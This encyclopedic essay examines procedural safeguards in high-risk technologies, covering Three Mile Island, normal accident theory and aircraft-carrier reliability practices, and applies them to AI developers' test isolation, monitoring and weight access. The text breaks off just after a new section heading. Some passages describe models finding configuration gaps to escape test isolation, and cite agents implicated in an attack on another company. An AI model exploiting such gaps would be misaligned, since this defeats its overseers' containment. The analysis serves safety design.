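# Whether safeguards that depend on operator discipline fail in high-stakes, complex technologies

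## What it means for a safeguard to depend on operator discipline

A safeguard depends on operator discipline when it works only as long as people follow its rules. Nuclear power stations, operating theatres, airlines and space agencies all rely on such safeguards, alongside walls, valves and automatic shutdowns that work without anyone's cooperation at the moment of danger. Companies that develop artificial intelligence (AI) also rely on operator discipline. Engineers and social scientists have long disagreed about how far to rely on it in technologies whose worst accidents are irreversible. "Operator" here means anyone whose conduct a safeguard depends on, including engineers, managers, contractors and, in some AI companies, software agents that do staff work.

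In *Safety barriers*, Sklet (2006) surveyed the literature and found no common definition of a safety barrier, although Norway's petroleum safety regulator already required companies to have them. Sklet defines safety barriers as physical or non-physical means planned to prevent, control or mitigate an accident. Sklet also draws a useful distinction between a barrier function, which is the job to be done, and a barrier system, which is whatever does it, and quite different systems can perform the same function.

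A developer that wants to test a new AI system without letting it reach the internet can, for example, instruct staff never to connect it. Alternatively, the developer can set the network software to block outside traffic and have someone verify the setting before each test, or use a machine with no network cable or wireless hardware.

The instruction is a **procedural safeguard**, a protection that works only if people carry out a required action or refrain from a forbidden one. The missing connection is an **engineered barrier**, a protection in the equipment or software that works without anyone choosing to comply at the time. The verified setting combines the two. The US Department of Energy, which oversees nuclear sites, counts "set points and operating limits" among engineered controls (DOE 2006), while its *Administrative Controls* covers procedures, record keeping and assessment.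 On that reading, the blocking is engineered and the verifying is administrative, though the blocking offers little protection if nobody notices that it is off.

Access controls and release procedures can fall on either side of this divide, because each can be mostly hardware or mostly habit. An **access control** is a rule or device that limits who can reach dangerous material or change critical settings. In the example, it might be a lock on the server room or a rule that only two named engineers may alter the network setting. A **release procedure** is the set of steps and approvals an organisation requires before it launches a system, deploys it or puts it back into use, such as the sign-off before the tested system goes to customers.

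Some measures improve safety without being safeguards in this sense. Sklet reserves the term "barrier function" for functions with a direct and significant effect on an accident, and calls the rest risk-influencing factors. A course that teaches staff why test machines stay offline is a risk-influencing factor, because it changes how well the instruction to keep them offline works but does not itself block traffic. People's actions can also be barriers. Sklet's illustration of a leak and fire at a process plant has nine barriers, including a worker's check of his own work, a third party's check of it, process shutdown, and the deluge that puts out the fire.

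### Slips, mistakes and violations

Failures of operator discipline are usually not failures of will, although the word "discipline" suggests they are. The psychologist James Reason drew the distinctions that safety regulators now use. In *Understanding adverse events*, Reason (1995) separated failures of execution from failures of planning. In a slip or lapse, the plan is sound but the operator doesn't carry it out correctly, as when a technician means to select "block" but clicks the line above it, or takes a phone call and forgets the check. In a mistake, the operator follows a plan that is itself wrong, as when a technician carefully verifies the setting on one network adapter, wrongly believing that the machine has only one.

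A violation is a deliberate departure from a rule. For example, a technician who knows that a machine must stay offline connects it for ten minutes to fetch a missing file. Britain's workplace-safety regulator, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), describes violations as usually well-meaning and rarely malicious, committed by people trying to get a job done efficiently, often with badly designed equipment or unworkable rules. Australia's offshore petroleum regulator, NOPSEMA, takes the same view in *Human factors* and adds a category of routine violations, which most people in a workplace commit.

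Different kinds of failure need different remedies. HSE advises that training cannot eliminate slips and lapses, which happen to skilled people on familiar tasks, but better design can make them rarer. Training does help with mistakes. For violations, HSE recommends practical rules that workers help write, explanations of why the rules exist, and better detection. A company that responds to every incident with a refresher course is therefore addressing mistakes but not slips, lapses, or violations.

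The ways of keeping the test system offline also differ in which failures can defeat them. Any of these failures can defeat the instruction. The verified setting prevents an absent-minded connection, provided that nobody botched or skipped the check. If the system has no connection, nobody can put it online by pressing the wrong button, and a violation takes some effort because somebody has to bring hardware into the room.

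*Human error* (Reason, 2000) argues against treating operators' errors as moral failures. It cites a figure that some 90% of quality lapses in aviation maintenance were blameless, and adds that the best people often make the worst mistakes. So although a procedural safeguard needs operator discipline, a lack of discipline is a poor explanation of why one failed.

### The ranking of controls

Occupational safety specialists rank protections by how much effort they require from people. *Hierarchy of Controls*, from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), puts elimination of the hazard first, followed by substitution of something safer, engineering controls and administrative controls. Administrative controls include limits on access to hazardous areas or machinery, as well as training and job rotation. Personal protective equipment comes last because it works only when workers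 wear it correctly and consistently. CDC ranks the first three levels higher because they control exposure "without significant human interaction", while the lower two need continuing effort from workers and supervisors.

The instruction to staff is an administrative control. Removing the connection is close to elimination, though it eliminates only the route to the internet and leaves the system under test as capable as before. The network setting is an engineering control, but a middling one by CDC's criteria, which favour controls that are part of the original design, need minimal user action, do not make the work harder and prevent users from interfering with them. A setting that any engineer can change fails the last of these. The same problem arose at Chernobyl, where, as Reason recounts, the operators violated plant procedures and switched off successive safety systems before the explosion.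 Those systems were engineered, but their protection still depended on people leaving them on.

CDC ranks controls for workplace exposures by how effective they generally are, and gives no failure rates. The ranking is a well-reasoned rule of thumb, but a highly ranked control can still depend on how people behave. *A situational analysis of how barriers to systemic failure are undermined*, a study of 50 accident reports from oil and gas drilling, found cases in which a design feature led operators to act in ways that bypassed a barrier. In a few, the barrier itself prompted the behaviour. Similarly, staff who cannot download anything to an isolated machine might start carrying files to it on portable drives, creating a connection that was not in the plan.

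CDC also notes that elimination and substitution are hardest to introduce into an existing process and may be simplest and cheapest at the design stage. This partly explains why organisations end up with so many rules, since they can still add rules once the equipment is in place.

### Three claims that are easy to confuse

The question of whether safeguards that depend on operator discipline fail in dangerous, complex technologies involves at least three claims, and evidence for one is often poor evidence for the others.

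One claim is that safeguards that depend on operator discipline must eventually fail. If each test independently carries the same probability p of a failure, the chance of at least one failure in n tests is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ, which approaches certainty as n grows. Reason's view that human fallibility "can be moderated, but it cannot be eliminated" implies that p is greater than zero. But the same is true of an engineered barrier, so the practical question is how large p is. A developer that runs 1,000 tests a year has about a 63% chance of a failure within ten years if p is one in 10,000, and about a 1% chance if p is one in a million. The sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of normal accidents offers a more substantive version of the claim, in which failures interact in ways that nobody foresaw. The usual reply cites research on high-reliability organisations, which run hazardous operations for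 long periods with very few serious accidents.

A different claim is that procedural safeguards fail more often than engineered barriers. Testing it requires failure rates for both when they perform the same function. A list of accidents in which somebody broke a rule does not provide these rates, because it omits the times people followed the rule and the times an engineered barrier failed, such as when a valve stuck. CDC's ranking reflects this claim but does not measure the failure rates.

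The remaining claim is that procedural safeguards fail under identifiable conditions. HSE names poor interface design, distraction, time pressure, workload, lack of competence, low morale, noise, and bad communication. Reason similarly observes that mishaps fall into recurrent patterns and that the same circumstances provoke similar errors whoever is on shift. The claim could be true even if procedures were, on average, as reliable as hardware.

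What an organisation should do depends on which claim holds. If failure is only a matter of time, it makes sense to limit the damage one failure can do or to run the hazardous operation less often. If rules are much worse than hardware, the organisation should replace rules with hardware where it can. If failure depends on the conditions, it can keep the rule, change the conditions and watch for known warning signs. If a hazard's first accident would be catastrophic, even a low failure rate may be too high, in which case the argument that failure is inevitable matters more than it would in a factory.

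### Why a clean record proves little

An organisation that has never had an accident will naturally cite its record. In the early years of keyhole surgery, surgeons reported series of operations without a death or serious complication. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, 1995) reminded them of a rule that the statistician James Hanley set out in 1983.

Suppose again that every trial carries the same accident probability p and that the trials are independent. The chance of getting through n trials without an accident is (1 − p)ⁿ. Now find the value of p at which so clean a record would have only a 5% chance of occurring:

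(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The result is the upper end of a 95% confidence interval for the accident rate. Eypasch recommends the approximation for n above 30, but even at n = 20 it gives 15%, compared with the exact 14%.

For n = 1,000, the bound is 3/1,000, or 0.3% (0.299% exactly). A developer that has relied on an instruction through 1,000 tests without an accident has not ruled out an accident rate of one in 333. At that rate, the next 1,000 tests would produce three accidents on average. If the true rate were one in 1,000, the first 1,000 tests would still be accident-free about 37% of the time. Lowering the bound to one in a million would take about three million tests without an accident. Eypasch's surgical series, none of which included a major vascular injury that led to death or the loss of a limb,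 were compatible with rates from four in 1,000 operations to 12 in 100.

The bound is an upper limit, but people can misuse it as an estimate. Winkler, Smith and Fryback (2002), in *The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems*, consider a new contrast agent for X-ray imaging that has caused no serious reaction in 167 patients. The 3/n rule gives an upper limit of 1.8%. Radiologists know that the old agent causes such reactions in 0.15% of patients, and an analysis that includes this knowledge lowers the limit to 0.11%. Deliberately assuming a high false-positive rate can also make a disease seem less likely than it is. The newborn daughter of one of the three tested positive for a rare disorder, after the screening programme had produced about 13,000 correct negatives. Using the 3/n limit as the false-positive rate implied a 1.8% chance that she had the disorder, while the estimate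 that used all the available information was 5.3%.

They advise being candid about everything one knows. For a safeguard, that means considering how similar safeguards have fared elsewhere, as well as the organisation's own short record. The wider evidence may raise or lower the estimate.

A more serious problem is that the 3/n rule assumes independent trials, and operations under a procedure are seldom independent. If one engineer checked the network setting once and 1,000 tests then relied on that check, the number of trials is closer to one than to 1,000. A day when nobody had reason to go online barely tests the instruction to stay offline. The failure probability p may also change, so a record from quiet months is weak evidence about the week before a launch, when a missing file is urgent and the person who could approve an exception is away. In all these cases, the true ceiling on p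 is higher than 3/n, possibly much higher.

### The operational safeguards of an AI developer

An AI company relies heavily on four safeguards, each of which combines equipment with people's conduct. One protects **model weights**, the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that determine how a model responds to its input. Anyone who copies a model's weights can run the model. Another is the **evaluation environment**, a computer system, meant to be isolated, in which a developer tests a model before release.

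| Safeguard | What equipment and software can do | What operators must still do |
|---|---|---|
| Isolated evaluation environment | Block traffic between the model and outside networks | Configure the blocks correctly, verify them, and leave them on when a test would run more easily without them |
| Monitoring | Record the model's actions and raise alerts | Read the alerts, judge them, and stop the run if need be |
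| Limits on access to model weights | Demand credentials, encrypt files, log copying | Grant few permissions, withdraw old ones, keep credentials private |
| Release approval | Hold back deployment until the required sign-offs are on file | Report bad results, and withhold the sign-off when the results call for it |

Isolation and monitoring matter during training as well as in tests, largely because of **reinforcement learning**, a method that scores a model's attempts at tasks and adjusts its weights to favour whatever scored well. If a way around a restriction raises the score, training can strengthen the behaviour that found it. Unlike gas in a pipe, which escapes where the metal happens to be weak, a model under test may try many routes to finish its task, so it may soon find a configuration gap that staff would never have noticed.

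Software agents also complicate the right-hand column. An agent that configures the test environment or reads the alerts is an operator, and the safeguard depends on its conduct as it would on an engineer's. Reason developed his categories for humans. An agent can faithfully carry out a bad plan, but it is an open question whether the remedies for human violations, such as explaining the point of a rule, have any counterpart for software.

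## Normal accident theory and how small failures combine

Charles Perrow's normal accident theory argues that in some technologies, failures that staff could handle separately will eventually happen together, however hard people try to run the technology safely. He based the theory on the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear power station in Pennsylvania on 28 March 1979, when several such failures combined and the operators made things worse by doing what they had been trained to do. Most advice about operator discipline treats failures one at a time, such as by redesigning a switch to prevent slips or making a rule more workable to prevent violations.

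### Three Mile Island, step by step

The reactor heated water under high pressure. This water passed through steam generators, where its heat boiled a separate supply, the feedwater, into steam that drove a turbine. A tank called the pressurizer, which held water with steam above it, kept the reactor's water at the right pressure. A relief valve on top of the tank opened if the pressure rose too high. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979), chaired by John Kemeny, reconstructed the accident almost second by second.

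Just after 4 a.m., with the reactor at 97% power, the feedwater pumps stopped. Water had probably leaked into the air system that operated some of the plant's valves, as it had at least twice before. The reactor's water could no longer shed its heat, so the pressure rose. The relief valve opened, as it should have. Eight seconds after the first pump stopped, the control rods dropped into the core and ended the nuclear reaction. Radioactive decay kept producing heat at about 6% of the earlier rate, so the core still needed cooling.

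Three emergency pumps started automatically to replace the missing feedwater, but a closed valve on each of the two emergency lines blocked the water. Staff had closed both valves two days earlier to test the pumps. Perhaps nobody reopened them, or somebody did and then closed them again by mistake. Two lights on the control panel showed that the valves were closed, but a yellow maintenance tag hid one light, and the operator who checked the pumps missed the other. Eight minutes passed before anyone opened the valves.

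Meanwhile, the relief valve had stuck open. It should have closed after 13 seconds, when the pressure fell back, but reactor water kept escaping through it. A light on the panel showed only that the signal to close had gone to the valve, and the operators took it to mean that the valve had closed.

Two minutes into the accident, the high-pressure injection pumps came on automatically and poured about 1,000 gallons of emergency cooling water a minute into the reactor. The pressure was falling, but the water level in the pressurizer was rising. The operators had learned never to let the system "go solid", or fill completely with water, because pressure then becomes hard to control. They took the rising level as a sign that this was happening, so within a few minutes they had shut down one pump and cut the flow from the other to less than 100 gallons a minute.

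At first the water level in the pressurizer rose because the pumps were adding water faster than it was escaping through the valve. About five and a half minutes in, the water in the reactor began to boil, and the steam pushed more water up into the pressurizer. The gauge kept rising while the reactor emptied, so the operators drained off still more water.

About 32,000 gallons of water escaped in the first 100 minutes, more than a third of what the cooling system held. The leak averaged 320 gallons a minute, about a third of what the injection pumps could supply at full flow. The President's Commission concluded that, even with the valve stuck open, the core would have escaped damage if the operators had not interfered with the pumps. The leak continued until 6:22 a.m., when somebody closed a backup valve. By then much of the core was above the water, and the commission estimated that the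 metal cladding had failed on around 90% of the fuel rods. Only 13 to 17 curies of radioactive iodine reached the environment, while the reactor's cooling circuit retained 7.5 million curies.

In Reason's terms, cutting the injection was a mistake rather than a slip or a violation, because the operators competently carried out a wrong plan that came from their training. An inspector checking for compliance with the rule against going solid would have found no violation. The written procedures were little help because, as the President's Commission found, operators could reasonably read them as calling for the wrong actions.

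However, the operators also disregarded an emergency procedure that could have saved the core. It required them to close the backup valve if the temperature in the pipe below the relief valve reached 130°F. A slight valve leak normally kept the pipe hotter than that. The shift supervisor remembered earlier readings of about 200°F, so when he saw roughly 230°F he attributed it to leftover heat. Nobody in the control room could tell that stricter obedience would help with the temperature rule but hurt with the pressurizer rule.

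### Perrow's two dimensions

Perrow wrote a paper for the President's Commission and developed its argument in *Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (1981) and the book *Normal Accidents* (1984). In a later encyclopedia entry, *Accidents, Normal*, he defined a **normal accident**, or system accident, as one in which two or more failures, possibly small, interact in ways that people could not anticipate in design, procedures or training. "Normal" refers to the accident's relation to the system, not its frequency. Perrow thought such accidents were rare and far outnumbered by component failure accidents, in which a part breaks and the consequences follow in a way that people can understand and could have prevented.

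Two properties make a system prone to normal accidents. **Interactive complexity** is the degree to which parts affect one another in unplanned and hard-to-see ways. Perrow's signs of this complexity include closely spaced parts, a component that serves several others at once, feedback loops, and instruments that give only indirect information. **Tight coupling** is the degree to which one event leads to the next without slack, delay or substitutes. In a tightly coupled system, the process cannot pause, the steps have a fixed order, and the only spares and buffers are those the designers thought to include.

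The properties vary independently, which gives four combinations:

| | Linear interactions | Complex interactions |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | A dam: engineers can understand a failure in one part, but may be unable to stop it from bringing down others | A nuclear power station: failures interact unexpectedly and spread before operators understand them |
| **Loose coupling** | An assembly line: a failure in the middle does not interact unexpectedly with one near the end | A university: decisions affect one another unpredictably, but staff can find a substitute teacher or reverse a bad decision |

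Complexity produces surprises, and tight coupling spreads their effects through the system. Universities have plenty of surprises, which Perrow remarks they even value, but they usually have time to recover. A dam failure may leave no time to recover, but engineers can understand what went wrong.

A system can also move between the quadrants. Air traffic control became more loosely coupled once technology allowed separation rules and narrow routes, and the jet engine is simpler and more linear than the piston engine it replaced. Perrow made his harshest recommendation for systems that could kill hundreds of people at once or contaminate large areas. He thought society should abandon them, cut them back sharply, or redesign them to be simpler and more loosely coupled.

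On Perrow's account, Three Mile Island involved four failures, three of which had happened before, and the staff could easily have dealt with any one of them alone. Designers struggle to prepare for combinations of failures because there are so many. A system of 100 parts has 4,950 possible pairs of failures and 3,921,225 possible sets of four. Nearly all of these are harmless, but nobody can check them all to find the dangerous ones, and operators cannot rehearse them.

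Accounts differ on how much each failure contributed. The President's Commission thought the closed feedwater valves had no significant effect on the outcome, although they confused the operators at a critical time. Rosztoczy, in *Root Causes of the Three Mile Island Accident*, argues that they could have helped cause the accident. If the commission is right, the stuck valve and the reduced injection were enough to cause the physical accident, and the other failures mattered because they made it harder for the operators to understand what was happening.

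### Local discretion, central control and extra safety devices

Perrow doubted that an organisation could provide both kinds of control that a complex, tightly coupled system needs. In a complex system, failures interact unexpectedly, and the people closest to the equipment have the best chance of working out what is happening, so they need the freedom to depart from the plan. But when the system is also tightly coupled, failures spread too quickly for debate, and operators need to obey central instructions promptly because only those at the top of the organisation can see the whole system. Perrow found that risky systems usually erred towards central control.

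Three Mile Island illustrates the dilemma, although it does not clearly favour either side. The automatic injection system, about as centralised as a decision can be, worked correctly, and the operators overrode it. But they did so because of a rule they had learned in training, and they lacked the understanding to see that it did not apply. Giving them more discretion without more knowledge of small leaks would probably not have saved the core. A rule against touching the pumps would have saved it, but the next unexpected combination of failures might have required someone to turn them off.

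The theory also casts doubt on adding another safeguard, the usual response to an accident. Every safety device is another part that can fail and can affect the others. Adding one to a system of 100 parts creates 100 new pairs and 161,700 new sets of four. Perrow counts a newly installed safety device among the four failures at Three Mile Island. Other precautions also caused problems there, since workers had closed the feedwater valves to test an emergency system, and the tag that hid the warning light was there for maintenance. The publisher's summary of *Normal Accidents* gives Chernobyl as another example, because tests of a new safety system helped produce the meltdown.

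None of this shows that safety devices do more harm than good on balance. The injection pumps were a safety device that would have prevented the damage. The political scientist Scott Sagan, who studied near misses in the US nuclear weapons system, went further than Perrow and argued that redundancy can do more harm than good. Perrow's more modest point is easier to accept. The benefit of a new safeguard is usually easy to see because it blocks a known path to an accident, but its dangers lie in combinations of failures that nobody has examined.

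### Can anyone measure complexity and coupling?

The sociologist Andrew Hopkins, one of the theory's most persistent critics, objects in *The limits of normal accident theory* that it covers only a very small category of accidents, that its concepts are ill-defined, and that it has little relevance to policy. The complaint about definitions is serious because the theory can make predictions only if analysts can judge how complex and tightly coupled a system is before it has an accident. Perrow placed dams and universities on his chart by judgement. If an analyst can call a system complex after it has had a baffling accident, the theory can fit any accident and has no predictive value.

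In *Operationalizing normal accident theory for safety-related computer systems*, John Sammarco, an engineer at a US mining safety laboratory, tried to supply the missing measures. He drew a computer system's requirements as a network, with an arrow wherever one variable depended on another, and calculated 15 measures of its structure. One was the number of independent paths through the network, which was one for a simple chain and five for a more tangled example with the same number of points.

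Sammarco then had 32 people operate a simpler and a more complex version of simulated lighting controls, with half starting on each. Participants rated the more complex version as less predictable, harder to observe and harder to use. Five of the 15 measures correlated with these ratings. The study shows that complexity can be measured in at least one kind of system and that it makes an operator's job harder. It tests only half of the theory, because it did not measure coupling or accidents.

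Frederick Wolf attempted a fuller test on oil refineries. In his main paper, *Operationalizing and testing normal accident theory in petrochemical plants and refineries* (2001), he notes that few people had tested the theory since Perrow's book appeared. As Sammarco describes the method, Wolf modelled each refinery as a set of processing units, the pipes that link them, and the points where they connect and where operators monitor and control the flow. He used this model to calculate an index of the maximum number of states the refinery could be in. Refineries that were both highly complex and tightly coupled had more accidental releases of hazardous material, and more fires and explosions.

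This is the best quantitative evidence for the theory, but it also fits the simpler explanation that plants with more equipment have more equipment failures. Most fires and releases are not normal accidents in Perrow's sense, and they may well have ordinary causes such as a corroded pipe. An index built from units, pipes and connections will also tend to rise with a refinery's size, and a bigger refinery has more places to leak.

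In a companion paper, *Normal accident theory validated*, Wolf (2002) studied 70 US refineries from 1993 to 1997 and found a statistically significant relationship (p = 0.01) between the resources available to a refinery and its record of accidental releases. Wolf suggests that tight coupling may come from budget decisions as well as from the manufacturing process. A refinery with few spare parts and no spare staff has little slack, whatever its chemistry requires. Despite the paper's title, this explanation supports Perrow's critics as much as Perrow, because managers can change a budget.

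It is hard to do much better than this because the accidents that matter most are so rare. Perrow points out that a catastrophe needs many conditions to coincide, such as a large toxic release, the right wind and a nearby population without warning. After a chemical leak at Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people in 1984, the US government counted 17 releases in the United States over 20 years that had the same catastrophic potential. None became another Bhopal because the other conditions were missing, so a researcher who counted only catastrophes would have missed all 17 and judged the period safe.

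### Was Three Mile Island a normal accident?

Hopkins (2001) also attacked the theory's main example in *Was Three Mile Island a 'Normal Accident'?*, arguing that management failures, particularly failures to communicate information, explain the accident perfectly well. The President's Commission found that almost the same accident had already begun at another plant, which strongly supports this argument.

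In September 1977, a relief valve stuck open at the Davis-Besse nuclear plant, which, like Three Mile Island, had a Babcock & Wilcox reactor. The pressure fell, the water level in the pressurizer rose, and the operators wrongly interfered with the injection pumps. There was no serious damage, because the reactor was at only 9% power and somebody closed the backup valve after about 20 minutes. An engineer at Babcock & Wilcox then warned in an internal memo that the same event at full power could well uncover the core. In January 1978, an official at the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) pointed out the danger of such an operator error, and an engineer at another utility sent the manufacturer and the NRC an analysis of the misleading water level. None of these warnings led to clear instructions for the operators at Three Mile Island.

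Derivan (2014), who was shift supervisor at Davis-Besse that day, defends the operators in the title of his paper, *TMI operators did what they were trained to do*. Hopkins would not disagree. He notes that Perrow wanted to shift blame away from front-line workers, and that a management explanation does this equally well. Hopkins and Perrow disagree about whether better management could have prevented the accident. No memo would have helped if the interaction was unforeseeable, but at least three people had foreseen the essential part of it, and the remedy was a page of instructions.

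Perrow had anticipated this objection, arguing in his 1981 article that people recognise warnings as warnings only in retrospect. A large industry produces many worried memos, and before an accident nobody knows which one describes it. In *Accidents, Normal* he adds that investigators find conditions A and B at an accident site and blame them, but never look at the plants that had A and B and no accident. This is a fair criticism of accident investigations in general, but it is less convincing for Davis-Besse, where the warning followed an actual event, named the specific error and came from the manufacturer's own staff.

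Perrow later narrowed the theory. In *Getting to Catastrophe* (2012), he describes a normal accident as one in which everyone tries very hard to play safe and the system fails anyway. He excludes Chernobyl, Bhopal and the 2011 disaster at the Fukushima nuclear plant in Japan because their managers did not play safe. In those cases, he writes, complexity and coupling aided the accident but did not cause it.

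Under Perrow's later, narrower definition, the accident at Three Mile Island, which inspired the theory, does not seem to qualify as a normal accident. He had written in *Accidents, Normal* that people at all levels of the company running the plant "did not appear to have tried very hard to prevent accidents." He would argue that the accident would eventually have happened even if they had tried. That may be true, but the accident is not evidence of it, because nobody has seen what the same plant would have done under careful managers.

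The President's Commission also called an accident like Three Mile Island "eventually inevitable", but it meant inevitable given the poor training, confusing procedures, badly designed control room and lost warnings, all of which people could fix. Perrow thought that some accidents would remain after people had fixed everything they could think of. Good evidence supports the Commission's claim. Perrow's is plausible for systems as complex as a reactor, but nobody has shown how often such accidents would happen. An organisation deciding what to do about a hazardous system needs to know whether to expect one in a century or one in a million years.

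Even if Hopkins is right about the cause, Perrow's account of the control room still holds. Trained operators could not tell what was happening because their instruments were indirect, several faults occurred at once, and the process continued while they tried to understand it. Such conditions weaken procedural safeguards because operators must recognise the situation before they know which procedure applies.

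### Where AI development falls

Several writers classed AI systems as prone to normal accidents before AI agents could work unsupervised for long periods. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) summarises a 2018 argument by Matthijs Maas, which cites the opacity of AI systems, the speed of their interactions, the competing objectives of their designers, and races between developers. It also cites Bianchi and colleagues (2023) on the same subject. In *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* (2021), Williams and Yampolskiy argue that giving AI components a broader role makes the whole system harder to understand and so causes more normal accidents. They add that any system will produce such accidents at a large enough scale. This goes beyond Perrow, who expected linear systems such as assembly lines to suffer mainly from component failures.

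These arguments support the claim about complexity better than the claim about coupling. Perrow's list of traits allows a rough comparison between the reactor and a typical training or test run at an AI company:

| Perrow's trait | Three Mile Island | An AI training or test run |
|---|---|---|
| Limited understanding | Operators did not realise that the coolant was boiling | Staff cannot reliably predict a model's behaviour from its weights |
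| Indirect information | A light showed the command, not the valve's position | Staff infer what a model is doing from scores, logs and summaries |
| Shared connections | One air system worked several valves | Several runs may share machines, network settings and credentials |
| No delay possible | The core needed cooling even after shutdown | Staff can usually pause a run and resume it from a saved copy |
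| Fixed sequence | Cooling could not wait for a diagnosis | Staff can postpone a test or do tests in a different order |
| Few substitutes | Only the installed pumps and valves could cool the core | Staff can often repeat the work on other machines |

The first three rows put AI development on the complex side of the chart. Opacity is probably the clearest match, since engineers understood reactor physics far better than anyone understands the inside of a large model. Shared infrastructure links projects that look separate on an organisation chart, so a change one team makes for its own convenience may weaken the isolation of another team's test.

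Suppose that a developer's control page displays the last instruction sent to the network equipment, and that the equipment never carried out an instruction to block outside traffic. Suppose also that the test machine shares login details with another project, and that the engineer on call must restart any run that stalls. Each of these conditions is minor, but together they could let a model under test reach the other project's machines, and an engineer who faithfully follows the restart rule would give it another chance each time. Reading the control page more carefully would not help because the page, like the indicator light at Three Mile Island, shows only that an instruction was sent, not whether it was carried out. Trying to send traffic out from the test machine would reveal the fault in seconds.

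The last three rows of the table fit the theory less well. A reactor keeps producing heat after its chain reaction stops, so it must still be cooled without fail, whereas a computing job does nothing more once it stops. Most of what an AI company does therefore resembles the work of other research and development firms, which Perrow placed with universities in the complex but loosely coupled quadrant. Surprises are common there, but people usually have time to deal with them.

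Some AI work is moving out of that quadrant, however, partly because agents act so fast. If 200 copies of an agent each take one action every ten seconds, and staff need 15 minutes to notice a problem and stop the run, the agents will take 18,000 actions before they are stopped. Being able to stop a run also does little good if nobody knows it needs stopping; OpenAI did not trace the July 2026 attack on the AI company Hugging Face to its own agents until a week after the attack had ended. And stopping a run does not undo what it has already done to other people's computers or retrieve copied weights.

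Deployment can tighten the coupling further. *The Missing Variable* (2025) describes a control room in which an AI system's alert directly triggers a human operator's action, which leaves less room for a second opinion. Once a hospital or power company depends on a model, switching it off may be dangerous. The reactor's need for continuous cooling came from physics, but AI developers and their customers create much of the coupling themselves through how many agents they run at once, what they connect them to, and whether they keep an alternative. Wolf's study of refineries suggests that budgets can also tighten coupling.

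Perrow's preferred remedy was modular design, in which a failure in one part of a system cannot spread to the rest. For an AI developer, this would mean separate credentials and networks for each high-risk test, even though sharing them is cheaper. *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* draws measures from Maas's analysis that address both complexity and coupling. Models that people can interpret would reduce complexity, while limits on autonomy, speed and integration into important services would loosen coupling.

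Loose coupling also offers AI developers a way around part of Perrow's dilemma. At Three Mile Island no action was always safe, since the operators did their worst damage by turning something down. When a test run can be stopped without harm, a company can let anyone on shift stop it but let only senior staff restart it. This gives local staff discretion when quick judgement matters, while decisions that allow time to think stay under central control. It works only for runs that are safe to stop, so the company has to identify them before something goes wrong.

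## High-reliability organisations and how they keep procedures working

The US Navy lets even the most junior sailor on an aircraft carrier's flight deck stop all flying without asking a superior. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, recorded this practice in the 1980s, in the field studies that introduced the idea of a high-reliability organisation. The studies are the best-known evidence that people can keep procedures working for a long time in the kind of system that worried Perrow. It is less clear whether the organisations succeeded because of their methods or their circumstances.

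### The Berkeley field studies

The political scientist Todd La Porte, the psychologist Karlene Roberts and the physicist Gene Rochlin began the work in 1984, according to Flight Safety Australia's *Safety in mind*. They studied flight operations on US Navy aircraft carriers, federal air traffic control, and the Pacific Gas and Electric Company (PG&E), which owned the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant in California. In *Advancing Organizational Reliability*, Roberts recalls that managers from all three organisations met for a day aboard the carrier *Carl Vinson* and felt they faced the same challenges. The team mainly watched people work, because they did not yet know enough to write a useful questionnaire.

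*The Self-Designing High-Reliability Organization* (Rochlin, La Porte and Roberts, 1987) follows the aircraft carriers *Carl Vinson* and *Enterprise* under four captains, from training off California to operations in the South China Sea. Research at the Diablo Canyon nuclear plant began in autumn 1989. *Regulatory Compliance and the Ethos of Quality Enhancement* (La Porte and Thomas, 1993) describes six months in which a team of seven spent more than 100 person-days at the plant and interviewed about 100 people. The team also watched one complete refuelling, part of another, and an emergency exercise with about 600 participants.

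The researchers had no common measure of reliability. On the carriers, they looked at landings without a lost aircraft, while Diablo Canyon's reputation rested largely on output. One reactor had run for more than 490 days without stopping, a record for its type, and the plant averaged about 90% of its capacity when the industry average was 58%. The reactors also tripped (cut power or shut down unexpectedly) three times during the six months. A trip is usually a response to a possible danger rather than an accident, but a long run at full power does not show how close a plant has come to an accident.

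### How a carrier lands an aircraft

A jet landing on an aircraft carrier catches a cable with a hook under its tail, and machinery below the deck resists the pull until the jet stops. The crew must set the resistance to match the aircraft's weight. If they set it too high, the cable can pull the hook off, and if they set it too low, the jet can roll off the end of the deck into the sea.

Before each landing, the crew identifies the aircraft's weight and speed, and separate teams in separate compartments set four arresting engines by hand. The control tower and the landing signal officer, who helps guide the pilot down, repeat the settings over the ship's communication channels, where as many as a dozen people around the ship may be listening. Rochlin and colleagues could make little sense of the chatter at first. They later realised that experienced sailors were listening mainly for departures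 from the routine, and reacted to them almost instantly.

Separate teams protect against a slip by one of them, but if the tower announces the weight of a lighter aircraft than the one approaching, all four will carefully set the same wrong figure. To catch the error, someone listening has to know what the figure should be. There is a fair chance that someone will, because most officers and many senior enlisted sailors know several jobs besides their own.

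Even the lowest-ranking sailor who notices such a mismatch has the authority and the duty to suspend flying, because events on the deck move too quickly for sailors to persuade an officer first. Officers may review the decision afterwards, but they do not punish mistaken stops and often praise correct ones in public.

The Navy still keeps its ranks. Decisions follow the hierarchy in routine periods and move to whoever has the relevant knowledge when the pace rises. La Porte and Paula Consolini described a similar change among air traffic controllers in *Working in Practice but Not in Theory* (1991). When traffic becomes heavy, colleagues gather behind the controller at the radar screen, watch for trouble and offer suggestions, while the supervisor mostly stands back.

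The system depends on constant training because almost the entire crew turns over about every 40 months, and about half of the officers leave each year. Schools on shore teach only the basics, so nearly everyone aboard is both learning a job and teaching one. Rochlin and colleagues expected this turnover to be a weakness, but concluded that it also helped, because newcomers question habits that long-serving petty officers must then defend, and crews have less chance to become complacent.

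In April 1987 the *Enterprise* made its 250,000th arrested landing, which amounts to about a million engine settings. The ship had no record of losing an aircraft to a wrong setting. By the 3/n rule, that puts the upper limit on the rate of such losses at about one in 83,000 landings. Experienced crew, relying on memory rather than a log, thought the whole fleet had made six or seven serious setting errors in 20 years. From this the researchers estimated a rate of about one error per million settings, or roughly one per 250,000 landings. A ship with that rate would have about a 37% chance of a record as clean as the *Enterprise*'s. The record therefore reflects well on the fleet, but it doesn't show that the *Enterprise* was better than other carriers.

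### Five principles and the reports that feed them

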